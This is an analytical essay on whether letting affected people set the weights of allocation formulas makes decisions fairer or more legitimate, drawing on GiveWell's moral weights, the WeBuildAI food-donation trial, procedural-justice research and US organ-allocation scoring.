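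GiveWell staff declared their weights publicly and under their own names. In a spreadsheet from GiveWell (2019), readers could choose a staff member from a menu to see the results under that person's weights, or enter their own. GiveWell (2018) also kept a public log of changes, including corrections. One person had entered some weights wrongly, and fixing them left the medians unchanged. The results also depended on who took part. When one person left the model and five joined, the estimates for four deworming charities rose by about 11%, although these people supplied some factual estimates as well as moral weights. When staff then revised their moral weights, the estimate for one charity rose by 12.7%. Staff could already see how each charity stood, so they were not behind a veil of ignorance, although nothing in the log suggests that anyone slanted their weights.

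GiveWell's staff knew the questions well but had little insight into the lives of the people the programmes serve, so GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports interviews with about 1,820 people, using two main methods. In the first, interviewers asked people what they would pay for a medicine that cut the risk of dying over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. The average was $204 for a child under five, and dividing that by the 0.005 reduction in risk gives about $41,000 per death averted. In the second, people chose between programmes that saved different numbers of lives and gave cash to different numbers of families.

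| Source of weights | Averting a death under age 5 | Averting a death at 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 100 | 100 |

The respondents put much more weight on saving lives than GiveWell had, and ranked children and adults in the opposite order. But these figures are not robust. Only about 34% could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk. In pilot surveys, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, so a question about a larger reduction in risk could have produced a value of life about 15 times lower. In the choices between programmes, 38% always preferred to save more children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. GiveWell suspects that some people feared seeming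 callous to the interviewer, which would mean that the presence of even one listener can change the weights people declare.

GiveWell didn't publish a formula for combining the survey with its earlier weights. Its new figure for young children, 100, was a little over halfway from 47 to the lower survey figure. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued saving lives at different ages, and this time it did state how it merged the inputs:

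- 60% for the donors' answers
- 30% for years of life lost, a standard health measure that also stood in for the survey
- 10% for one staff member's earlier weights, which were near the staff median

The survey's answers about age were too erratic to use directly, so the people the programmes serve influenced the age weights only through a stand-in. GiveWell gave donors the largest share mainly because their answers produced what it considered the most plausible curve. It therefore chose the shares after seeing what each source would contribute, which declaring weights in advance is supposed to prevent. IDinsight describes GiveWell's system as one of "deference to recipient preferences". That overstates recipients' influence on the age weights, although the survey did help to raise the value of saving a life relative to increasing income.

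The weights listed by GiveWell (2025) still rest on this work. They are 84 for averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 2.3 for averting a year of healthy life lost to disability. Recent spreadsheets show GiveWell's single set of weights beside a conventional set, with a column where readers can enter their own. GiveWell says in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that it is not satisfied with its approach and that many people, including some of its staff, value the outcomes very differently. The differences matter for funding because, by GiveWell's estimate, doubling the weight on consumption would put a programme to raise incomes, now rated at six times the value of cash transfers, level with a life-saving programme rated at ten times.

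*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes IDinsight's attempt to improve the survey in 2025 with pilots in Kenya and India. IDinsight gave people more time to think, checked their understanding more carefully and tested payment schemes meant to reward honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. In Kenya, about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh saving one more child. IDinsight recommends keeping the 2019 willingness-to-pay method and says GiveWell is preparing to collect more data with it.

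## Do people find decisions fairer when they had a say over the weights?

Suppose the housing office has always weighted need, waiting time and local ties equally, and now averages the weights that the three groups declare. Both formulas rank the applicants in the order Z, Y, X, so Z gets the flat either way. If people now think the decision is fairer, the reason must be that the office asked them for weights.

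Asking people for weights could have three benefits. People may think better of the procedure because the office consulted them, those who lose, such as X, may accept the loss more readily, and the new weights may direct flats to people with stronger claims. Evidence for one benefit isn't evidence for the others. X could feel consulted and still appeal, and both X and Y could be content with a formula that is no fairer than the old one.

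### Building a formula for donated food

The first trial was WeBuildAI, a voting system that Lee and colleagues built over a year with a Pittsburgh charity called 412 Food Rescue. Dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, because dispatchers tended to think of the ones they had used recently. The charity had not planned this and wanted to spread the food more evenly.

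The trial began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Drawing on earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors for the formula, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, choosing one from each pair, and a computer estimated their weights from these choices. In a second session, participants scored each factor directly and tried the scores out on a few pairs. Thirteen people then answered 50 to 100 more questions to update the model learned from their choices. Finally, the researchers showed each person the learned model and the one based on their scores, under neutral names, along with the cases on which the two disagreed, and asked which was closer to their beliefs.

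Fifteen people finished all the individual sessions. Ten of them preferred the model learned from their choices, and five preferred the scores they had stated. For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of answers to new questions, compared with 78% for the stated scores. Many participants had built the learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking, which may partly explain its advantage.

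The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his stated scores even though they predicted 76% of his answers and a learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should start from principles, not case-by-case choices. One of the charity's own staff found that her stated scores favoured poor areas while her choices favoured short drives, and she decided that her choices were closer to what mattered in practice.

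The participants' models then voted on each donation using the Borda count. All but one of the participants who were asked thought some groups should have more votes than others. The researchers averaged the vote shares these participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
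| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

One employee's model counted about five times as much as one food pantry's. Participants reasoned that staff run the service and know all of it, while donors are no longer involved once the food leaves. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, ranked donors lowest or joint lowest. The final system used all 23 models, so the eight people who left early still had a vote.

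The people who eat the food had the most at stake but had no say in WeBuildAI. Lee's group explains that they seldom know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants were volunteers, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who answered a survey about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

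### Did the results become fairer?

The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
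| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are good results by the charity's own aims. Food went to more organisations and to poorer areas, and volunteers would have driven slightly less. But choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so spreading donations evenly doesn't require carefully chosen weights. It is more impressive that WeBuildAI favoured poorer areas without lengthening the drives.

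It is harder to credit participation with that improvement, because the researchers compared WeBuildAI with busy people working from memory, not with a formula whose weights the staff had chosen alone. Any formula that gave points for a long gap since the last donation would have spread the food more widely, and any formula that penalised distance would have shortened some trips. The simulation therefore supports replacing unaided choices with a consistent rule, but it can't show how much involving 23 people improved the rule. The simulation also made the formula's task easier than it would be in practice. It excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take a type of food, but it couldn't determine which of the others would have accepted the donation.

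Whether a result is fairer also depends on the measure. The Gini index compares organisations regardless of size, but those in the trial served between 20 and 500 people a month, so an equal number of carloads for each would have meant very unequal amounts of food per person. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) show how much the measure can matter with an invented case, in which an employment agency offers coaching to people who a computer predicts will find a job afterwards. The predictions were right for 77% of white job seekers and 72% of Black ones, a gap of five percentage points. But 88% of white job seekers got a place, compared with 67% of Black ones, a gap of 21 points. Participants who were prompted to consider what each group stood to gain and which people deserved the places chose different measures from participants who were not.

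Asking more people won't necessarily produce an agreed measure. Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, collected 106 sets of answers about five ways to allocate courses to university students. About 77% of the choices went to the two methods that guaranteed every student the best possible minimum. But participants split fairly evenly on whether students with better grades should have priority, and more of them favoured it when the places were in medical specialisms. Long focus group discussions clarified people's reasons but brought no consensus. The study shows that lay people can make informed choices between allocation rules, but it did not test whether being asked made the rules seem fairer to them.

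### What the food charity's participants thought

Lee and colleagues' evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews. Every participant interviewed said that the charity's openness to different groups had improved their view of the charity and of the system's fairness. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard it is to choose between similar recipients. Four said they felt more motivated to work with it.

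These answers can't show whether participation made people see the system as fairer, or by how much, because no comparison group saw the same system without having helped to build it. The people who left early missed the final interviews, and those who stayed had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the system was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the people who made it.

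Participants may also have been responding to the dispatcher's role rather than to the vote. WeBuildAI only recommends twelve organisations, and a dispatcher makes the final choice, which nearly everyone welcomed. Experiments on government algorithms often examine this kind of human involvement. For example, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, used short descriptions of policing, school admissions and refugee placement to study how perceived fairness depends on how much officials leave to a machine. Letting an official overrule a formula is a different safeguard from letting applicants help set its weights, so an office can't infer much about support for applicant involvement from support for official oversight.

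The interviews reveal more about what happens when people see one another's weights. The charity's staff put far more weight on travel time and the time since the last donation than on anything else. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to fresh food. After seeing the staff's weights, she still called the system fair because many people had made it, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether the others had built their models as carefully as she had.

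Her reaction is only one person's, but it shows that someone can approve of a procedure and still lose trust in the organisation that runs it. Her loss of trust is not obviously a failure, since she had learned about a real disagreement. The same openness reassured eight participants, who saw that everyone shared their basic priorities. It also corrected one staff member's overestimate of how much volunteers cared about short drives.

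### What the charity used afterwards

The researchers planned to put the system into service. The tool that followed seems to have kept the idea of a ranked list but not the votes. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, to work with Min Kyung Lee and a colleague. It is part of the software platform that 412 Food Rescue uses. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. The description mentions no stakeholder votes or declared weights.

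Distance and the gap since the last donation are also the two factors that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. The tool doesn't use data on food insecurity in each area, a factor close to what the disappointed volunteer wanted. Food Rescue Hero says this is because such data are missing for some of the places where its partners work. Still, if a formula leaves out a factor because nobody can measure it everywhere, the people who voted for it lose just as much as if someone had overruled them.

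The tool may well have helped. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the tool was launched. Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. Some of the increase could have happened anyway, because sites that have had unusually few deliveries tend to recover, and the total number of donations may have grown. Even if the tool caused the whole increase, that is evidence for ranking recipients by distance and recent donations, not for letting people vote on how to rank them.

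*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that 412 Food Rescue adopted another algorithm's recommendations about when to notify volunteers and when to step in, and that its deliveries became more efficient. A general reluctance to use researchers' algorithms therefore doesn't explain why the votes disappeared. The other algorithm had a single agreed aim, which may have made it easier to adopt than one that needed 23 people's models.

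### Why being asked matters to people

Psychologists use the term "procedural justice" for the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, and they had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to algorithms. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed an early theory that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. Process control is influence over the evidence and the rules for weighing it, so declaring weights is a form of process control. Outcome control is the power to change or appeal against the decision.

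People may value having a say because they expect it to get them a better result, or because they take the invitation as a sign of respect. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated these two explanations in a laboratory experiment on setting students a work target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter settled the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control accounted for only part of the benefit of speaking.

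People may find a procedure fairer when they can express a view, even if they don't. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to express a view predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually expressing one did not. If this holds for weights, a housing office could improve its standing even with the many people who receive its form and never fill it in.

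Both experiments are good evidence that people like being asked. They also give reason not to judge a scheme by how fair people say it is, because people can feel consulted without having had any influence. If an office collected everyone's weights and then ignored them, people might still think its decisions were somewhat fairer, at least until someone recomputed the formula and found out. Whether feeling consulted gives the office any right to decide is a separate question. The experiments also involved students with little at stake, and none of them declared weights for a formula.

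### Do people accept a bad result more readily?

To answer this, researchers have to look separately at the people who were refused. Suppose applicants rate the fairness of a housing decision from 1 to 7. Those who get a flat give it an average of 6 if they had a say over the weights and 5.5 if they didn't, while those who are refused give it 4 and 2.5. Having a say raises the rating by half a point in the first group and by a point and a half in the second. Only the second group's figure bears on whether people accept a bad result, and a single average for all applicants would hide it. The interviews at 412 Food Rescue couldn't provide this figure, because WeBuildAI had not yet refused anyone a real donation.

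What people are rating also matters. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, review research in which people's satisfaction with a result depended more on how fair the result was, while their opinion of the institution depended more on how fair the procedure was. They also argue that the procedure matters most to people when the result is bad. Someone who declares weights and is refused a flat may therefore think better of the office than they otherwise would, but be nearly as unhappy about the refusal. "Accepting" the result could mean thinking better of the office or being less unhappy with the result, and an office that wants fewer appeals needs to know which of these has changed.

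In *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, groups of five solved problems under four arrangements, ranging from no control over how the group decided to control over both the process and the decision. The researchers then told them that they had done well or badly. Control over the decision tended to make the procedure seem fairer when the feedback was favourable, whereas some other experiments find that control helps most when things go badly. The comparison with a housing list is loose, because a group told that its answers were poor may blame itself, while a rejected applicant can blame the housing office.

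The closest experiment to an automated allocation comes from Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. They brought together 71 people in 23 groups, who used a website called Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person entered how much they wanted each item. The algorithm then looked for the division with the largest product of everybody's gains, much as Nash's bargaining rule does. Participants rated the fairness of the division from 1 to 7 at three points:

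1. after seeing only who got what
2. after an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's preferences
3. after trying out changes on a screen and discussing them as a group, with the power to alter the division

At the first point, people rated the fairness of their own share 5.4 on average and that of the whole group's division 4.8. The explanation reassured people who had worried that someone else was stuck with unwanted items, but it upset others by revealing that some people had gained much more than the rest. It generally didn't change the minds of people who had thought their own share unfair. After the third stage, all the groups considered the division fair, although only five of them (22%) had changed it.

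The other 18 groups came to see an unchanged division as fair, which supports the idea that people accept a given result more readily once they have power over it. In the five groups that made changes, the results may also have become fairer, at least to the people who agreed to them.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of control, though. Every group went through the stages in the same order, and no group rated the division a third time without first having the power to change it. The last stage also combined that power with a conversation. In interviews, 45 people mentioned that the discussion had helped them understand what others wanted, and 17 mentioned discovering that no better division was possible. The conversation may account for most of the effect, and a form asking for three weights doesn't involve a conversation. Participants were also dividing chocolate bars, which are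 easier to give up than a home.

Two side effects would matter to a housing office. Once participants saw how their own entries had shaped the division, many felt responsible for it, and 12 said that any unfairness was the participants' fault, not the algorithm's. Applicants who declare weights might similarly blame themselves or one another for the result, even though the office chose the criteria, the rating scales and the rule for combining the weights. The scores also discouraged people from changing the division. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both agreed, but the group kept the original division after a third person pointed out how far the giver's total would fall.

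The screen for trying out changes might have a different effect on a housing list. The snack groups often found that any change made somebody worse off, which helped them accept the division they had. An applicant like T, rated 45 on everything, would have a similar experience, since no set of weights puts T first. But X could reach the top of the list by putting enough weight on need. X would then know which choice of weights had kept them from getting the flat, and might find the refusal harder to accept than before.

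## What happened when the US transplant community was asked to weight organ allocation?

A lower place on an organ waiting list can mean death. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the US rules for allocating organs from deceased donors, supervised by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Since 2020, OPTN has asked patients, professionals and the public to weight the criteria for allocating lungs, kidneys and livers. Only the lung score has come into use, and in 2026 OPTN changed that score's weights before inviting public comment on the change.

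### From fixed classes to a composite score

OPTN traditionally sorted candidates into classes and ranked them within each class. As Larkin (2022) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, this created hard boundaries, for example between candidates inside and outside a circle around the donor's hospital. If the circle has a radius of 250 miles, a very ill candidate 251 miles away can rank below people inside it who could safely wait for months. A composite score, like the housing office's formula, includes distance as one criterion among several, so an extra mile lowers a candidate's score by a fraction of a point instead of moving them to a lower class.

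The kidney exercise ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022. Participants used AHP to make 28 comparisons, covering every pair of eight criteria. Each criterion appeared as a short description of a patient. Four days after the start, OPTN clarified that when a comparison involved a "very nearby candidate", participants should assume the other candidate was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anyone who answered before then may have imagined a smaller difference in distance.

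The overall preferences in the 28 comparisons fit a single order:

1. a candidate who has no way to get dialysis (medical urgency)
2. a candidate who is biologically very hard to match
3. a child and a past living donor, between whom opinion was split
4. a candidate likely to live a long time after the transplant
5. a candidate who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. a liver recipient who now needs a kidney
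7. a candidate close to the donor's hospital

Medical urgency ranked first, but it would affect fewer decisions than that ranking suggests because, as one participant pointed out, people rarely lack access to dialysis. Another participant opposed the criterion, saying it was very easy to game.

Some people described preferences that no fixed weight can express. Several thought distance should count for much more when a kidney is lower quality, since such kidneys tolerate a long journey badly. Other comments show how easily people can misread a comparison. One person chose the nearby adult partly because they believed the child was now over 18, although the question was about patients under 18.

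### Who took part

The kidney exercise had 431 participants. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 11% were other transplant, medical or research professionals, 10% were patients, 8% worked for the organisations that recover organs, 6% worked in tissue-matching laboratories and 1% were members of the public or others. The patient group had about 43 people, mostly transplant recipients or their relatives. At most about 20 people answered as patients still waiting for a kidney.

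Larkin warns that the overall weights lean towards the views of hospital staff, and gives a second set of weights in which the six groups count equally. That set has the opposite problem, because each member of the public counts about 65 times as much as each hospital professional. Larkin also tells the kidney committee that the exercise is not an opinion survey and that its members should read the comments alongside the numbers.

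The liver exercise of early 2023 drew 1,033 people, more than twice as many as the kidney exercise. Even so, at a meeting summarised by OPTN (2023), a member of the liver committee asked whether it was appropriate to use the results at all, when transplantation involves many more people than took part. The member also asked whether the results gave enough weight to children and to people who need an intestine, two small groups that other participants can easily outnumber when turnout is large.

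### What the committees did with the answers

The vice chair replied that the committee's job was to assimilate the results into its own preferences. OPTN had treated the kidney results similarly. The kidney committee would consider them alongside its own ratings and the legal requirements, then choose which sets of weights to simulate. Participants were therefore advising a committee that had no obligation to adopt their weights or even stay close to them.

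At the liver meeting, one member cited the public's answers to support giving children high priority. Another wanted shorter journeys to be a top priority because the new lung score had increased travel and cost. A committee that can draw on public answers, simulations and its members' experience can find support for many different weights.

Simulation also changed the purpose of the weights. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, writes that they became design features in machine learning optimisation exercises more than statements of values. In these exercises, a computer estimates how different weights would affect deaths, transplants and travel, then searches for the weights that produce the best combination. Suppose the public gives children a weight of 20 because it wants fewer of them to die waiting, and a simulation shows that 12 would be enough.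 The designers could choose 12 and reasonably say they had respected the public's aim.

This is a sensible use of simulation, since people usually know more about the results they want than about the weights that would produce them. But participants in the exercises compared criteria and did not set targets, so somebody else had to decide how many extra miles of travel one fewer death was worth, which is the kind of trade-off the public's weights were supposed to settle.

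By November 2025, OPTN had paused its work on composite scores for other organs. More than three years after the kidney exercise, the answers had not been used to allocate any kidneys.

### An earlier argument about kidneys

The public had more visible influence on an earlier reform, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the 2000s, OPTN considered ranking kidney candidates largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have added more years of life in total but disadvantaged older people, and patients were among those who objected. A later plan to match most kidneys to recipients by age ran into federal law on age discrimination.

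The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept a much smaller version of the idea. They give the 20% of adult candidates expected to live longest the first offer of the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. They also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps people who joined the list late.

People in that debate were responding to specific proposals, could see who would lose, and could reject a criterion outright. In 2022, participants weighted criteria that a committee had already chosen, before anyone had simulated the effects of the weights. But pairwise comparisons take minutes, whereas the earlier reform took about ten years, and few people on dialysis can follow a policy debate for that long.

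### The lung score in use

The lung score replaced the old classes in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the score's original weights and the ones that replaced them in 2026.

| Criterion | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival (more points for people likely to die sooner without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
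| Biology (blood type, antibodies and height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access (children and past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency (closeness to the donor's hospital) | 10 | 15 |

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of national and multicentre studies, reports that early results under the 2023 weights included more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival after transplant. Access seems to have improved for short people, women and some patients whose antibodies make them hard to match. People with blood type O and those with the most antibodies were still at a disadvantage, and donor lungs travelled further.

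A Columbia University study, described in HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025), compared the score's first year with two earlier periods and also found substantially better results for people on the list. Mary Raddawi, who presented the study, says in ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* that lower mortality among sicker patients makes sense now that the score considers many factors, including urgency. But the old system also ranked people by urgency within each class, so sharing lungs over longer distances may explain as much of the improvement as the weights do.

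These results compare one period with another, so a change in the supply of donor lungs could have contributed to the difference. They also cannot show what the public exercise added, because no version of the score used weights chosen without it.

### Why OPTN wanted to change the weights

The rules require organisations that recover organs to offer them in list order. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found that allocation out of sequence, in which a lung goes to someone other than the next person in line, had risen since the score took effect. The board asked its lung committee to consider giving more weight to distance.

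HRSA suspected that the new lists were too cumbersome to follow. According to the minutes of the committee's October meeting (OPTN, 2025), the median number of hospitals with a candidate in the first 25 places had risen from about 8 to 15. Staff must give hospitals time to reply to each offer, and one participant said reaching the twentieth place could take more than 11 hours. Staff might therefore skip ahead to a hospital likely to accept. Out-of-sequence allocation was more common when more hospitals appeared near the top. HRSA also said compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation more, but not in the West.

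Other evidence fitted this explanation less well. Most of the skipping happened early in the list, before staff would have had to contact many hospitals. Committee members noted that a few organisations accounted for most of the cases. The committee preferred to investigate those organisations, let staff make offers in batches, and bring forward measures OPTN had already approved, such as filters that remove hospitals unlikely to accept a particular lung. It opposed any change to the score that was expected to increase deaths.

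In November, the committee reviewed simulations of three new distance scales with different weights. The benefits were modest, according to the minutes (also OPTN, 2025). With a weight of 15% and a scale that gave far fewer points beyond 400 nautical miles, the median journey would be about 100 nautical miles shorter, and the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places would fall from 16 to 14. That would reverse only a small part of the increase since 2023. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly in the simulation, but within its margin of error. The shortest candidates, who are disproportionately women, might get slightly fewer transplants.

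HRSA's representatives answered that the forecast of deaths was partly speculative, because the model used data from 2024, when about 15% of lungs went out of sequence, and so couldn't fully describe what was happening. They also said that disorderly allocation exposed OPTN to lawsuits and diverted money from patients. Another argument for acting is that the published weights don't determine who gets the lungs when staff skip people on the list. A slightly worse formula that staff follow could therefore be closer to what the public was promised than a better one they ignore. This argument would need evidence that two fewer hospitals would make staff follow the list, which the simulations couldn't provide.

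All 12 members who voted chose to leave the weights unchanged while OPTN monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15% weight with the steeper scale, and three abstained.

### A vote first and comments afterwards

Three days later, on 20 November 2025, the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15%. It used an emergency procedure that lets a change take effect before public comment. According to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025), the board had heard that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling and, for lungs, was close to its level before the score was introduced. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once people were no longer aware of being watched, and what the decision would mean for restarting work on other organs.

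The five-point increase in the weight for closeness changes the trade-off between criteria much more than its size suggests. One rating point for closeness used to offset 0.4 of a point for waiting list survival, and now offsets 0.64. Suppose two candidates differ only in that one is rated 25 points higher for waiting list survival and the other 50 points higher for closeness. The first would have led by 1.25 points under the old weights, but the second leads by 1.6 under the new ones.

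Patient groups objected to the decision and to how it was made. In a letter supported by 17 other groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board had overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice without communicating clearly or engaging patients. The letter describes the advice fairly but omits that the committee had named the board's choice as its fallback.

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) argues that OPTN had shown neither that lung allocation still had a problem nor that the new weights would solve it, and that OPTN had not completed the additional modelling the committee wanted. It adds that out-of-sequence allocation of livers and kidneys began to rise after OPTN started sharing those organs more widely, although neither organ used a composite score. This is evidence against blaming the score itself, but it gives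 some support to the board's remedy, because if wider sharing causes out-of-sequence allocation, more weight on distance might reduce it.

The emergency procedure is hard to justify on the timetable alone. The new weights didn't take effect until May 2026, more than five months after the vote. The comment period lasted about six weeks, from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). OPTN could have held it and considered the replies before the weights changed, without delaying the change.

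By the last days of the comment period, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website. The site supplied a template letter, so the comments are better evidence of organised opposition than of the weights each person would choose. Some people added their own reasons. A parent in Oregon wrote that the state had no lung transplant centre and that their daughter, who spent more than three years on a waiting list, had to travel to another state for her transplant. For about two weeks, visitors to the official page couldn't see the newest comments. OPTN (2026) attributes this to a fault in the page, which staff investigated after a board member raised it.

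At the same meeting in June, another board member asked for published data on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, which would help people judge the emergency change. HRSA was still working on the data. Deaths will be harder to judge. An analyst had warned the lung committee that too few people die on the waiting list for a short period of monitoring to reveal a significant change, and that some of the harm might appear as patients being sicker by the time they receive a transplant.

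OPTN has since turned to out-of-sequence offers. Its August 2026 agenda (OPTN, 2026) includes a policy on them, intended for public comment in September, but no vote on the lung weights. In November, HRSA announced on its news page that the board had approved two policies on patient safety and donor families, but did not mention a decision on whether to keep the new weights.

### Who can change weights after a consultation?

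The people who compared criteria advised a committee, and the committee advised the board. The board's freedom to decide is less clear. HRSA had told the lung committee that it would not dictate a policy, but an OPTN (2026) summary of an executive committee meeting describes the board's vote as a response to an HRSA directive. The process did not require anyone to repeat the public exercise before changing the weights.

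OPTN also applied the change to people already on the list. HRSA (2026) confirms that all lung candidates received updated scores, so patients who had joined the list under one set of weights were now waiting under another. By contrast, a public buyer in the European Union must state its weights before companies bid. Past living donors had likewise donated under the old weights, and their maximum fell from 5 points to 4.7. Even a cut this small might matter, because a living donor in the kidney exercise had said that donors were told they would go to the top of the list if they ever needed a transplant, and that anything less would be bad faith.

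A housing office could do the same thing even after careful consultation. Suppose it publishes the average of the three groups' weights, which gives Z the flat. If an official later raises the weight on need from 40% to 47% and cuts the other two in proportion, X gets the flat instead, by 58.5 points to 58.2. The consultation protects Z only if the office has also published a rule about who may change the weights, for what reasons and with how much notice.

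An office can't promise never to change its formula, because it may discover that the formula is doing harm. It could promise to consult people again before any change that isn't urgent, and count a change as urgent only if the office could put it into effect sooner than it could hold a consultation. It could also make emergency changes temporary, as the lung resolution does. The new lung weights expire 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts or replaces them following public comment, so the board has to vote again by about May 2027 to keep them.

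## Is a formula legitimate because affected people set its weights?

Patient groups objected to the new lung weights partly because of how the OPTN board had set them. This objection was about legitimacy, or good standing to decide. A housing office has a better claim to legitimacy if affected people set the weights in its formula, but that alone isn't enough.

### Believing in a decision and having a right to make it

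"Legitimacy" also has a meaning that is easier to measure. For the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows Weber and treats legitimacy as recognition by an audience. Many philosophers instead ask whether the claim to decide is justified, whatever people believe. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) is closer to this view, arguing that a system could allocate resources without discrimination and still lack legitimacy because the community had no say in its goal.

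People can be wrong about whether the use of a formula is justified. Suppose the housing office promises to average the three groups' weights, which would give Z the flat, but it uses 50, 30 and 20, so X wins. The declarations are sealed and the office says it kept its promise, so applicants trust the result, although the office had no right to use those weights. Now suppose the office averages the weights honestly, but a false rumour spreads that an official picked the winner. Hardly anyone then believes the office has a good claim to decide, although it does.

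Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, found that people can come to see decisions as more legitimate without gaining any power over them. In their experiment with 181 online workers, some participants used a display of other people's views and experiences on topics such as the minimum wage. Everyone saw decisions that went against their own stated preferences, but using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate. Participants voted before they explored the display, so it gave them no extra influence. Hearing why others disagreed may have given them good reasons to accept the result, but a display like this could also make people more comfortable with a rigged vote.

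Even a right to decide doesn't guarantee a just result. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. X could accept that the office had the right to use the average weights and still think those weights undervalue need.

### The case for letting affected people decide

Weights are value judgements, and experts have no special authority over those. A doctor can estimate how much a damp flat harms a child's lungs, but she can't learn from medical training how many points of waiting time should offset a point of need. LaCroix (2026) argues similarly in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that engineers can't settle whether an AI system is "aligned" until someone has decided whose goals it should serve, which LaCroix regards as a question of governance. Experts can still tell people what a set of weights would do. This argument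 counts against leaving the choice to experts, but it doesn't show that affected people have a better claim than elected councillors.

The claim that a formula is legitimate because affected people set its weights depends on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The usual modern defence appeals to autonomy. On this view, people should direct their own lives, so when a decision has to be collective, they should at least share in making it.

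It is hard to decide who counts as affected. Robert Goodin's 2007 paper, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, gave the broadest answer. As Fung and Gray summarise it, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Allocating a single flat might affect taxpayers, local schools and people who haven't yet thought of applying. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs in which electorate. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that campaigners for global democracy have not explained clearly enough what is wrong with people being affected by decisions they had no part in.

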